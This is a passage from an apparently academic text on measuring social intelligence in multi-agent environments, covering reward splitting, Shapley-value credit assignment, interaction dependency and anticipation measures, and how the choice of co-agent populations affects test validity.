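Adding the two parts gives back the original rewards. The common part is the game we got by putting both prisoners in one team. In the table, blaming lowers a player's reward by 1/3 in the common part but raises it by 1 in the opposed part, which gives the net gain of 2/3. In matching pennies the common part is 0 everywhere, so the whole game is opposed.

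Kalai and Kalai use the split to recommend how two players should divide what they can earn together. Player 1 gets the highest reward available in the common part plus the amount it can guarantee itself in the opposed part. Player 2 gets the same highest reward minus that amount. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives each player 1/3, because the guaranteed amount is 0. A player with a stronger position in the opposed part would get more than an equal share. The recommendation assumes that players can make binding agreements and pass rewards to each other, which the social intelligence definition doesn't provide for.

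The split needs no such assumption. For small games, it has a clear advantage over slot reward dependency, because it shows what the players stand to gain from each kind of behaviour and doesn't change with the population. It is harder to use for football, which has more than two players and would need a table with a row or column for every complete plan a player could follow, but a tester can estimate correlations just by having the agents play many matches.

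In 2020, Yuhang Song and colleagues presented Arena, a platform for building multi-agent games. It lets designers combine common and opposed interests in layers. The designer arranges the agents in a tree, with individual agents at the ends of the branches and groups where the branches meet, and gives each group a reward scheme. A competitive scheme fixes the total of the members' rewards, and a collaborative scheme is one in which their interests don't conflict. Other schemes mix the two, make each agent's reward depend only on its own behaviour, or give rewards that no agent can influence.

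For example, a designer could make two football teams compete to win a match while the players in each team also compete for a top scorer's bonus. Definition 3 can't describe this as a game between two teams, because teammates no longer receive identical rewards once one of them gets the bonus, and the definition then treats every player as a separate team. Averaging the bonus over the team would restore the two teams but remove the rivalry inside them. The single division τ is easier to analyse than Arena's tree, but many human groups, such as colleagues who want the same promotion, look more like the tree.

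### Alliances that form and break

In the 2014 definition, the rules assign each slot to a team, and no agent can change sides. In an alliance, by contrast, agents choose their partners and may abandon them, and the partners need not receive equal rewards.

The division into teams, τ, does not capture the alliances that agents form during play. In one game with three agents, each agent is its own team and names one of the others in every round. If two agents name each other, they get 1/2 each and the third gets −1. Otherwise, everyone gets 0. If the same two agents pair up in every round, they average 1/2 and the third averages −1. If alliances shift so that all three pairings occur equally often, everyone averages 0. τ is the same in both cases.

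The score includes what an agent gains from its alliances, because those gains are part of its reward, but it doesn't record how the agent got them. An agent that averages 1/2 may have been good at winning and keeping a partner, or the other two agents may simply have had a habit of naming each other's rivals.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo measure how much agents gain from anticipating their partners. The measure includes partners from different teams who face a third team, so it partly allows for alliances. Insa Cabrera later limits it to teammates and suggests that a separate property could cover alliances, but doesn't define one.

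Forming teams can also be part of the game. *Beyond the high score* (2025), a study of populations of agents in social games, describes earlier work that trained agents to negotiate over who would join a team. The agents' rewards correlated strongly with the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a group's earnings according to each member's contribution. In such a game, an agent's own reward gives some indication of its usefulness to others, unlike a reward shared equally by a fixed team.

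### Who earned the shared reward?

Giving every member of a team the same reward can hide large differences between them. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) examined predators trained by a method that gave them all the same reward, and found that some caught the prey much more often than others. But the number of catches doesn't fully measure a predator's contribution, because one that blocks the prey's escape may never catch anything, yet the team might fail without it.

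In 1953, the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to measure each member's contribution to a team's result. If members join one at a time, an agent's Shapley value is how much the result improves when the agent joins, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Suppose three predators, X, Y and Z, chase a prey 100 times. Alone, X would catch it 12 times, Y 6 times and Z never. X and Y together would catch it 24 times, X and Z 18 times, and Y and Z 12 times. All three together would catch it 36 times. The predators could join the chase in six different orders.

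| Order of joining | X adds | Y adds | Z adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| X, Z, Y | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Y, X, Z | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Y, Z, X | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| Z, X, Y | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Z, Y, X | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Equal sharing would credit each predator with 12 catches, whereas the Shapley value credits X with 18, Y with 12 and Z with 6. Z gets credit even though it catches nothing alone, because it makes the others more effective.

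The case for this division is a proof, cited in *Shapley Machine* (2025), that only the Shapley value satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the team's total (efficiency), agents that make the same contributions must get the same share (symmetry), and an agent's share in two games combined must equal the sum of its shares in each (additivity). The proof needs a strong form of efficiency, which also gives nothing to an agent that never adds anything. Without that requirement, equal sharing would also satisfy all three conditions. The uniform rewards of the 2014 definition therefore differ from the Shapley value in one principle, which is that they also reward agents that add nothing.

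Teammates get the same reward in a match, even if one contributes much less than another. The social intelligence score can still reveal their individual contributions because it compares agents placed in the same open slot, and an agent that makes its team win more often scores higher. In a large team, one agent may change the result so rarely that the tester needs a great many matches to see the difference.

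The Shapley value also requires a result for every smaller group. A team of five has 32 possible groups, including the empty one, and a team of ten has 1,024. *Collective eXplainable AI* notes that exact calculation takes too much computation in environments with hundreds of agents. The rules may also make smaller groups impossible. A game that requires teams of five can't run with only two agents, so the tester must decide whether to fill the empty slots with agents that stand still, agents that move at random or some other substitute, and the values depend on that choice.

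Removing one agent at a time from the full team takes less computation. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, adapt this idea into a measure whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of agents. For the three predators above, removing X reduces the team's catches by 24, removing Y by 18 and removing Z by 12. The ranking is the same as before, but the numbers add up to 54, although the team made only 36 catches. The method can also mislead when agents duplicate each other. If either of two predators could do the job alone, removing one makes no difference, so both get 0, whereas the Shapley value would give each of them half the credit.

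*Collective eXplainable AI* set the speeds of three predators at 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, and found that faster predators contributed more, as measured by the Shapley value. This is a useful check on the measure because the speeds give a good idea of the right order in advance. It is weaker evidence that the measure works in harder cases, where an agent contributes by coordinating well with particular partners.

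### Credit in mixed teams with opponents

The ordinary Shapley value also assumes that each agent appears only once and that the team has no opponents whose ability might vary. Neither assumption fits the line-ups in the 2014 definition, which may contain several copies of an agent and usually include another team. *Heterogeneity Breaks the Game* (Zhao and Hernández-Orallo, 2022) extends the Shapley value to allow for repeated agents and opponents of varying ability. It treats a team as a multiset, a collection that may contain the same item more than once, so the measure can compare teams made entirely of copies, teams with no repeated agents, and teams in between.

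Five learning algorithms can form 35 different teams of three, which gives 1,225 ways to match three predators with three prey. Because the number of combinations grows so quickly, Zhao and Hernández-Orallo compare ways of estimating the measure from a sample of them. When they applied the measure to a predator-prey game, some algorithms that had an advantage in uniform teams, where every member uses the same algorithm, lost it in mixed teams. Anyone who tested only uniform teams would have recommended those algorithms for mixed teams, where they were no better than the alternatives.

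How agents share rewards also affects what they learn. *The impact of sociality regimes on heterogeneous cooperative-competitive multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Zhao and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) compares selfish, egalitarian and altruistic reward schemes in a predator-prey game, keeping the total reward the same. Predators earned about twice as much under the selfish scheme as under the egalitarian one, and more than five times as much as under the altruistic one. For the prey, the selfish scheme brought gains of about 40% over the egalitarian scheme and 100% over the altruistic one. The results were similar for uniform and mixed teams.

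These results come from one game, but they complicate the use of teams to encourage cooperation. When a reward depends on everybody's actions, a learning agent gets only weak evidence about the effects of its own. If agents learn during the test, a low team score may mean that they are bad at cooperating, or that they could not tell which of their actions had helped.

*Shapley Machine* uses Shapley's conditions to train agents that must work with unfamiliar teammates. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same conditions to teams whose members may come and go. Such teams don't fit easily into the 2014 definition, which gives every environment a fixed number of slots. A tester would have to include enough slots for the largest possible group and treat an empty slot as a kind of agent.

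Li and Cao instead divide credit by the nucleolus, a rule that makes the most dissatisfied group within the team as well off as possible. A group's dissatisfaction is how much more it could have earned by itself than its members receive. For predators X, Y and Z, the nucleolus gives the same 18, 12 and 6 as the Shapley value, but the two rules often give different splits. Their method let several small coalitions develop within a team during training. In predator-prey and the combat game StarCraft, it learned faster and performed better than four other methods, especially in the hardest scenarios. These coalitions are closer to alliances than to the fixed teams of Definition 3, although all the agents still work towards a common result.

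When there is no reward to divide, it is still possible to estimate each agent's causal influence from the agents' policies alone, as Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) do using an information-theoretic version of the Shapley value. This could help an observer understand a team whose goals nobody has written down as numbers. The estimate doesn't give the expected average reward that the social intelligence score requires, so a tester would have to report the estimate alongside the score.

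## When does a game with several agents require social ability?

A game can have several agents, even arranged in teams, without requiring social ability. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo give the example of an agent looking for the way out of a maze by itself, which is a solitary problem. Two agents in separate, identical mazes each have the same problem, because neither can see, help or obstruct the other. This is true even if the tester combines their results into rewards that look cooperative or competitive.

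Let an agent's result be 1 if it escapes and −1 if it stays lost. The tester could reward each agent with its own result, the mean of the two agents' results, or half the difference between its own result and the other's. An agent that always escapes would then earn the following.

| Other agent | Own result | Mean of both results | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays lost | 1 | 0 | 1 |

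If both agents get the mean, their rewards always rise and fall together, so the slot reward dependency is 1 and the game counts as purely cooperative. If they instead get half the difference, one agent's reward rises as the other's falls, so the dependency is −1 and the game counts as purely competitive. The agents still don't interact in either case.

Correlated actions are no better as evidence. Both agents may turn left at the first corner simply because it looks the same to them. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore look for sensitivity, meaning whether the evaluated agent would act differently, or earn a different reward, if the tester replaced its co-agents.

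### Acting differently and earning differently

Action dependency is the weighted share of cases in which changing the co-agents changes what the evaluated agent does. To calculate it, the tester takes every pair of different line-up patterns, u and v, and compares the evaluated agent's actions in the two:

AD = Σ w(u) × w(v) × D(u, v) / Σ w(u) × w(v), summed over all such pairs.

Here w(u) is the weight of pattern u. In its simplest form, D is 1 if the agent's actions differ between the two patterns and 0 otherwise. For agents that act partly at random, D compares the probabilities of their action sequences, because two runs could differ by chance.

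In one example, an agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with three equally weighted co-agents: an unconditional cooperator, a constant blamer and a copier. If the evaluated agent is also a copier, it always cooperates with the cooperator and the other copier, but blames the blamer from the second round onwards. Its actions differ between the two co-agents in two of the three possible pairs, so its action dependency is 2/3. A constant blamer acts the same way with everyone, so its action dependency is 0.

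Reward dependency uses the same formula, but D compares the agent's expected average rewards. The constant blamer always blames, whoever its co-agents are, but it earns 1 with the cooperator and −1/3 with each of the other two, so its reward dependency is 2/3.

The reverse can also happen. In the next table, the evaluated agent is the matcher in matching pennies and plays against either a co-agent that always shows heads or one that always shows tails.

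| Evaluated agent | Reward against heads | Reward against tails | Action dependency | Reward dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows heads | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The copier has a reward dependency of 0 because it adapts well enough to beat both opponents. The agent that always shows heads has the highest possible value because it can't adapt. A high reward dependency may therefore reflect an agent's inability to cope with some co-agents, and a low one doesn't show that the game is solitary.

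Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo average both properties over a set of evaluated agents and over slots. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one agent, but it can hide the pattern in the table. If half the evaluated agents are copiers and half always show heads, the action dependency and reward dependency are both 1/2, although neither kind of agent has both dependencies.

The choice of D matters too. Under the simplest rule, rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 differ as much as rewards of −1 and 1. An alternative is the relative difference |a − b| / (|a| + |b|), which is 1/2 for rewards of 1 and 1/3. But it gives the maximum of 1 to any two rewards with opposite signs, even 0.01 and −0.01.

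To compare two action sequences, the tester could count the changes needed to turn one into the other, or compare how often the agent takes each action. Neither method measures how long the agents affected each other. A few steps of contact early in the game may permanently change what an agent does, so that its action sequences differ almost everywhere.

### Doing better against a pattern than against chance

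Both dependencies can be high even if the evaluated agent cannot predict what its co-agents will do next. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo regard anticipating others, or having a theory of their minds, as crucial to social intelligence, but find it hard to formalise. They approximate it by comparing a co-agent that may follow a pattern with a random agent, which chooses each action with equal probability.

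In competition, the benefit of anticipation is

1/2 × (R against the co-agent − R against a random agent).

The factor of 1/2 keeps the result between −1 and 1. For each evaluated agent, the definition uses the co-agent in the population that gives the largest benefit. It then averages over the evaluated agents and over pairs of opposing slots.

No agent can beat or lose to a random agent in matching pennies over a long run, so the second R is always 0. The first R lies between −1 and 1, which puts the benefit between −1/2 and 1/2. A copier playing as the matcher against an agent that always shows heads reaches 1/2, and so does an agent that always shows heads itself. The proof of the upper limit in the 2014 paper uses an agent of this kind, which shows heads as the matcher and tails as the mismatcher against a co-agent that always shows heads. It needs the first round to find out which side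 it is on and never changes its move after that.

The prisoner's dilemma has a wider range, from −2/3 to 2/3, and the agent that reaches the top is even less impressive. It blames until the other player first blames, then cooperates forever. It averages 1 against an unconditional cooperator. Against a random agent, it soon starts cooperating and averages 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × (−1) = −1/3. Its benefit is therefore 1/2 × (1 + 1/3) = 2/3.

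A constant blamer also averages 1 against the cooperator but 1/3 against the random agent, so its benefit is 1/2 × (1 − 1/3) = 1/3. The first player's benefit is twice as large only because it does worse against the random agent.

Negative values are just as ambiguous. In the predator-prey game, competitive anticipation ranges from −1 to 1/2. Three predators that coordinate correctly always catch the prey, so even a prey that flees as well as possible averages −1. If a random agent replaces one of the predators, the same prey nearly always escapes and averages almost 1. Competitive anticipation is therefore about 1/2 × (−1 − 1) = −1. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo interpret low values as failed anticipation, but this prey may anticipate its pursuers perfectly and still be unable to escape. The comparison doesn't separate an opponent's predictability from its skill.

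For teammates, the benefit adds up both agents' rewards when they play together and subtracts what each earns when a random agent takes the other's place:

1/4 × (R₁ together + R₂ together − R₁ with a random agent − R₂ with a random agent).

This is undefined in matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma, where nobody has a teammate. If we put both prisoners on one team, as before, two unconditional cooperators each earn 1/3 when paired together and 1/6 when paired with a random partner. Their benefit is 1/4 × (1/3 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6) = 1/12. This is positive even though each ignores the other, because a partner who always cooperates is more useful than one who cooperates half the time.

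Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge another problem with larger teams. When success requires everyone to coordinate, a single random member can ruin the effort, and comparing pairs of agents may reveal little about how well the two work together. They suggest extending the formula to the full team.

### Back to the mazes

With suitable agents, the two mazes have positive values on all these properties. Suppose the evaluated agent always escapes, knows two ways out, and switches routes whenever its last reward was below 1. If the rewards are half the difference, it earns 0 beside an agent that escapes and 1 beside one that stays lost, so its reward dependency is 1. It changes routes only in the first case, so its action dependency is also 1.

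Suppose a random agent escapes in half its runs. The evaluated agent then scores 1/2 when paired with the random agent and 1 when paired with the agent that always stays lost, so the competitive benefit is 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/4. If both agents get the mean instead, two agents that always escape have a cooperative benefit of 1/4 × (1 + 1 − 1/2 − 1/2) = 1/4.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo mention that the agents in the mazes are unaware of each other except through the effect on their rewards. This exception matters because a policy in their definition may depend on past rewards. The properties are more useful for ruling games out. If each of a wide range of evaluated agents acts the same way and earns the same reward whoever its co-agents are, the game can't be testing how agents deal with others. High values don't settle whether a game requires social ability, so someone still has to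 examine how the agents affect each other.

### Five games compared

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo apply the properties to five games. For each property, they look for the agents that give the lowest and highest possible values, weighting slots and line-up patterns equally. The first three rows of the table come from formal analysis, although the upper limit for reward dependency in predator-prey is a conjecture, and some of the proofs for that game treat "almost always" as "always". The last two rows are informal estimates, because Pac-Man and RoboCup football are too complex to analyse formally.

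| Game | Action dependency | Reward dependency | Competitive anticipation | Cooperative anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1/2 to 1/2 | Undefined |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −2/3 to 2/3 | Undefined |
| Predator-prey | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1/2 | −1 to 1 |
| Pac-Man (estimate) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Some gain, probably modest | Almost the full range |
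| RoboCup football (estimate) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Large gains and losses | Almost the full range |

The first two columns don't distinguish the games. Whenever agents can observe each other's moves, an agent may ignore them or respond to them, so action dependency can be 0 or 1. The ranges show the values that different choices of agents could produce, rather than what a tester should expect. The ranges can narrow once the tester fixes the population, so the properties are more informative about a complete testbed than about a game.

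The anticipation columns are more informative, but even there the extremes may come from odd agents. In the proof that competitive anticipation can reach 1/2 in predator-prey, none of the agents needs to watch any other. When the evaluated agent is a predator, it and the prey both always head for the bottom right corner. It catches that prey every time but rarely catches a random prey, which gives a benefit of 1 in each predator slot. When the evaluated agent is the prey, it stays in the top left corner and gains nothing, which lowers the average to 1/2.

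### Why none of the five is a valid test

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo conclude that none of the five games is a valid test of social intelligence. By valid, they mean that a test covers the whole ability and nothing else. They return to this in their 2015 paper, where they explain that a test can fall short by leaving out part of the ability or by including other abilities.

Matching pennies is too narrow a test of social ability. It involves no cooperation, and a program designed only for this game may beat people at it while being useless elsewhere. The game does reward some skill at reading others. In a 2011 tournament for computer programs, only strategies that found patterns in their opponents' play did better than random. But a player that tosses a coin averages 0 against every opponent, however capable, which is a strange result for an agent with no intelligence.

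In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a simple agent that always blames the other player holds every opponent to an average reward of −1/3 or less, however intelligent the opponent is. The game lets players on different teams help each other, but it can't be used to test cooperation within a team.

These are good reasons not to use either game alone, but weaker reasons to leave them out of a larger set, since the definition averages over many environments and one game could supply what another lacks.

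Predator-prey involves both competition and cooperation, but it can't distinguish between agents above a certain level. Once the three predators coordinate well enough, they win every time, however good the prey is. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo think Pac-Man has the same limit, because four ghosts that work together can make the player's efforts useless. Both games may still be suitable for testing less able agents, if the tester chooses the co-agents carefully.

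Football doesn't have this ceiling, because better players make the match harder for their opponents. But players must also judge how the ball will move after a kick, so a robot that understood its teammates and opponents perfectly could still lose by misjudging the ball. For this reason, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo reject football too.

This last verdict seems too strict. They accept elsewhere that a test may involve other abilities if those abilities play a minor role or the tester can assume that every agent has them. A football match between robots that all use the same ball-tracking software would come closer to meeting that condition. Predator-prey and Pac-Man have the same problem as football, since they also take place in a space. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo admit that any such game tests some spatial ability, which would be very hard to subtract from the score.

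### Six features of a better game

From this comparison, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo derive six features that they would want in a better environment:

1. It has at least two teams with at least two agents each. With three or more teams, agents can also cooperate across teams.
2. Agents influence one another's rewards.
3. Rewards are limited and depend only on what the agents do, so that no slot has an advantage.
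4. It has no easy equilibria, meaning stable situations in which capable agents all keep repeating the same actions.
5. It offers different kinds of spaces to move in, so that agents can't specialise in one.
6. Agents can influence which actions are available to others.

The sixth feature is rare in the five games. Football has a little of it, because a robot knocked over by another robot can only stand up. In richer games, agents might block a door to stop an opponent or open one for a teammate. But action dependency doesn't separate these effects from paying attention, because a robot that ignores everyone will still produce different action sequences if some opponents knock it over and others don't.

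The fifth feature conflicts with the demand for a pure test. More varied spaces discourage specialised tricks, but they also give agents with good spatial skills more ways to do well. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo hope that, with enough variety, such advantages would cancel out on average. That would work if different spaces favoured different agents, but an agent that navigates well everywhere would keep its advantage.

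The list does not cover communication, which Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo leave for later work. They note that agents can already communicate through their actions, and suggest adding a few actions that other agents observe immediately and that could serve as signals. They prefer this to a fixed language because any set protocol would favour the agents that already know it.

Their properties don't cover deception either. In matching pennies, a mismatcher that alternates between heads and tails beats a copier in every round after the first, because it leads the copier into the wrong move each time. Its anticipation benefit is 1/2, the same as for a mismatcher that shows tails against someone who always shows heads, so the measure doesn't distinguish leading an opponent into wrong moves from playing a move that happens to beat a predictable opponent.

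### Later measures of influence

*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), which studies teams of people and AI systems, examines the influence itself, without a random baseline. It looks for pairs of actions in which one agent, the giver, does something that a second agent, the receiver, later uses. In a kitchen game, the giver might put down an onion that the receiver picks up. The pair counts as constructive only if the object ends up in a state that the goal requires and the agents aren't just passing it back and forth unchanged.

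The two mazes would contain no such pairs, however the tester changed the rewards. The measure also shows who contributed to whom, which is hard to learn from a shared reward. But it needs a description of the goal and of the objects that matter, and it fits cooperation better than competition. It also doesn't establish that the giver anticipated anything, since an agent that puts every onion on the same counter out of habit still counts as a giver if another agent uses the onions.

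*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) addresses the problem of the common source in cooperative games where each agent may see only part of the situation. One of its measures is how much an agent's action reveals about another agent's simultaneous action, beyond what their current observations already explain. The value is 0 when two agents turn left because they see the same corner, since the observation accounts for both choices. It is positive when two agents see two landmarks and always go to different ones, but vary who goes where.

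Accounting for current observations doesn't remove every common source of correlation. Two agents that observe nothing and alternate between left and right in step will always match, so each one's action can be predicted perfectly from the other's, even though neither has influenced the other. The measure can also err in the opposite direction. If one agent always takes the left landmark and the other always takes the right, their actions never vary, so neither action gives any new information about the other, and the measure is 0 even though the agents have divided the work perfectly. The paper uses separate probes for influence that develops over time and has a direction, which a measure of simultaneous actions can't capture.

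A counterfactual comparison, between what happened and what would have happened if the agents had acted differently, comes closer to the idea of influence. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the agents' collective effect on each part of a game's state, such as the position of a box they have to push. It uses the estimate as an extra reward in training and gives more credit for effects that the agents sustain over time.

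In its box-pushing experiment, this reward alone made both boxes move more. But the agents also influenced things that required no coordination, including their own positions, and influenced the boxes too little to complete the task effectively. Since having an effect on the world or on each other was not enough, the result supports the 2014 paper's decision to consider rewards separately from actions. It also suggests that a tester should check which effects matter for the task.

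A single number may be too little for that. *Coordination Matters* (2026) groups its measures for cooperative games under four headings:

- interference and duplicated work
- success at tasks that require joint action
- the division of labour
- the cost of turning coordination into progress

It doesn't combine the detailed measures into a universal score. A tester could use them to distinguish predators that fail because they get in each other's way from predators that fail because one of them does nothing, while cooperative anticipation could give both teams the same value. But the detailed measures depend on the environment, which makes games harder to compare.

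Any measure based on changes in behaviour also has to allow for chance. An agent that tosses a fair coin for ten rounds produces one of 1,024 equally likely sequences. If a tester records one run with each of two co-agents, the sequences will almost certainly differ, and a careless calculation will give an action dependency of 1. The correct value is 0, because the probabilities are the same with both co-agents, but the tester needs repeated runs to find that out.

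Real teams of AI agents can vary considerably between runs. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) measured coordination in teams of AI coding agents in two sessions with the same model. In a task where the work passed along a chain, no results differed significantly between sessions. In a task where the agents were free to organise themselves, 13 of 27 results did. The time between sessions doesn't explain the contrast, since the sessions for the chained task were further apart. Tasks that leave more room for coordination may be the most interesting for testing social ability, but they are also where a single run is least reliable.

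## Who should the other agents be?

A demanding test of social intelligence needs able co-agents, but the tester can't tell how able they are without testing them first. Solitary tasks don't have this problem. A maze is the same for every agent, and the tester can estimate its difficulty from the length of its description. Chess also has fixed rules, but its difficulty depends on the opponent. An agent that wins half its games against beginners is much weaker than one that wins half against champions.

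Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that if the co-agents are drawn at random, the tester can compare two agents tested with the same co-agents but cannot place either on a general scale.

### Co-agents with no ability

The same researchers ran experiments in 2012 that complicate the idea that difficulty comes from the co-agents' ability. They used the network of cells in which people had earlier competed with Q-learning, but with nine cells and several agents at once. Agents in the same cell split its reward. Three of the six agents were Q-learning and two related learning algorithms, SARSA and QV-learning. The others were an "oracle" that knew where the source of positive rewards would move next, a "trivial follower" that stepped towards that source whenever it was in a neighbouring cell, and an agent that moved at random.

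| Agents present | Steps | Average reward of the learning algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 10,000 | Approaching the follower's, which is slightly above 0.5 |
| All six | 10,000 | About the same as the random agent's |
| Three learners and the random agent | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |
| Three learners | 100,000 | Close to 0.2 for two of them, about 0.1 for QV-learning |

Some drop was inevitable because six agents were sharing rewards that one had previously collected alone. But the learners did almost as badly when the only other agents were fellow learners and an agent with no ability. They keep a separate estimate for every arrangement of agents they have seen, and each extra agent can multiply the number of arrangements by nine.

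Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that a test might work with co-agents less able than the agent under evaluation. That may be right, but the learner's collapse is weak evidence for it. The learner failed because its table was too large, and the experiment doesn't show that it would have failed at dealing with others. They guessed that people would still cope in the crowded version, but they didn't test this, though it would have been a more informative comparison.

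### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

In 2011, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had already proposed a way out of the circle. Their Darwin-Wallace distribution borrows from biological evolution, in which each generation lives among the descendants of those that did well in the last. It assigns a probability to every possible agent and revises the probabilities repeatedly:

1. Give each environment μ the probability 2^(−K(μ)), as in Legg and Hutter's formula. The description of μ leaves out the agents.
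2. Give each agent π the starting probability 2^(−K(π)), so that generation 0 consists mostly of very simple agents.
3. Draw an environment and, independently, the agents that will share it.
4. Let them interact for a number of steps.
5. With a fixed probability, replace the environment with another from the same distribution. Remove each agent with a probability that depends on its past rewards, and replace it with one drawn from the previous generation's distribution.
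6. Use the agents that result as the distribution for the next generation, and return to step 3.

Only the agents evolve while the environments stay as simple as they were at the start, so any increase in difficulty in later generations must come from the agents. The tester doesn't need to know an agent's ability in advance and can use its generation number instead.

Nobody can carry out these steps exactly, because no program can compute K. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe the distribution as uncomputable "in so many ways" and suggest a practical substitute in which a tester certifies agents at one level of intelligence, then uses them as the co-agents in the test for the next level. Existing AI programs could fill the lower levels.

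A related procedure comes from Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* (2012). The Turing test compares a machine with a human. In their recursive version, Turing machines, which are mathematical models of computer programs, replace the human. The machines play matching pennies against a sample of other machines, and each one's score is its average result. The tester then updates the weights:

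new weight = (r × old weight + (1 − r) × score) / the sum of the same expression over all the agents.

The number r, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the weights change. The scores must not be negative, or an agent could end up with a negative weight. The rewards in matching pennies range from −1 to 1, so a tester would first have to rescale them to between 0 and 1.

### Where the recursion starts and where it ends

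A population of three agents illustrates the procedure: an unconditional cooperator, a constant blamer and a copier. They play the long prisoner's dilemma, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The copier needs a slightly longer program, so we give it a starting weight of 20% and the others 40% each. The table compares the published rule, with r = 1/2, with a simpler rule that multiplies each agent's old weight by its score, roughly as natural selection does. Each cell gives the percentage weights of the cooperator, the blamer and the copier, in that order.

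| Generation | Published rule | Multiplying by the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 40, 20 | 40, 40, 20 |
| 1 | 32, 39, 29 | 32, 47, 21 |
| 4 | 28, 36, 36 | 10, 62, 27 |
| 8 | 29, 35, 36 | 2, 47, 51 |
| In the long run | 29, 35, 36 | 1, 0, 99 |

Under the published rule, the weights settle when each agent's weight is proportional to its score. The constant blamer scores only a little less than the copier, so it permanently keeps more than a third of the population. Under the multiplying rule, the blamer's share grows while there are cooperators to exploit, then it loses to the copiers once the cooperators are nearly gone. A tester who stopped at generation 4 would get a population of mostly blamers, and one who waited would get copiers. Neither population is more "evolved" in a way that would make it the better test.

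The result also depends on the starting population. Without the copier, the multiplying rule ends with only blamers. The Darwin-Wallace distribution avoids this in theory by giving every agent that a program can describe some probability at the start, but a real test can include only a sample of these agents. The starting probabilities also depend on the reference computer that defines K.

The process may also never settle. If agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the lead keeps rotating among them under the multiplying rule. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues don't prove that their own rule converges, and they say the calculation seems intractable even with sampling and limits on the number of steps. As an alternative, they suggest ratings like those used for chess players, which need far fewer games.

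Their paper also discusses another way to avoid this circularity, which one of its authors, Bill Hibbard, had proposed earlier. Hibbard sorts opponents in matching pennies by the computing resources they use, such as time or the number of internal states. An agent's level is the highest class in which it can defeat every opponent, so the tester knows how demanding each class is before anyone plays. But an agent that beats almost every opponent falls to the bottom class if it deliberately loses to a single very simple one. The paper notes that humans could end up there for the same reason, and therefore argues for averages. Averaging over infinitely many opponents requires weights, which brings back the problem of choosing a population.

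Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo find it hard to turn the recursion into a definition of social intelligence or a way of creating test environments. They leave the population open in their own definition, but suggest that a tester could start with undemanding co-agents and bring in better ones as the evaluated agent's ability becomes clearer. This would avoid spending time on games that are far too easy or too hard, but the raw averages of agents that faced different populations would no longer be comparable.

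### The best and worst populations for a game

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo examine how much a tester can gain or lose through the choice of co-agents by considering two extreme choices for each game and property. For the worst case, called Left, they choose the co-agents that minimize the property's highest possible value, whichever agents are evaluated. For the best case, called Right, they choose the co-agents that maximize its lowest possible value.

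Reward dependency, the share of cases in which changing the co-agents changes the evaluated agent's reward, has a worst case of 0 in all five of the paper's games. This happens when all the co-agents behave identically, because replacing one with another then can't change any evaluated agent's reward. Even the richest game is therefore useless for testing social intelligence if its co-agents are all the same.

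The best case varies more. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, and two agents are enough to achieve it, one that always cooperates and one that always blames. With the cooperator, an agent gets 1/3 when it cooperates and 1 when it blames, so it averages at least 1/3. With the blamer it gets −1 or −1/3, so it averages at most −1/3. Every possible agent therefore earns different average rewards from the two. No population can guarantee such a difference in matching pennies, because an agent that tosses a coin averages 0 against everyone.

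Predator-prey lies in between, with a guaranteed value of about 13/28. If the population has two members, they can fill the three places around the evaluated agent in eight ways, which gives 28 pairs of line-up patterns to compare. On average, at least 13 of those pairs would give the agent different rewards. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe 13/28 as an approximation.

A population can guarantee a high value for a property and still be a poor choice. The cooperator and the blamer are very crude co-agents, and neither responds to anything the evaluated agent does. Adding nine more of each would lower the reward dependency of an agent that always cooperates from 1 to 100/190, or about 0.53, because 90 of the 190 pairs would then compare two agents of the same kind. Reward dependency measures contrast between co-agents and gives little indication of whether dealing with them takes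 any skill. The best population for one property may also be poor for another, since each property was optimised separately. For action dependency, even the best population guarantees nothing in four of the five games, because an agent can always ignore the others.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known demonstration of how the population affects a ranking comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. The first tournament had 14 entries and 200 rounds per match. The winner was the simplest entry, Tit for Tat (the copier from the earlier examples), submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport.

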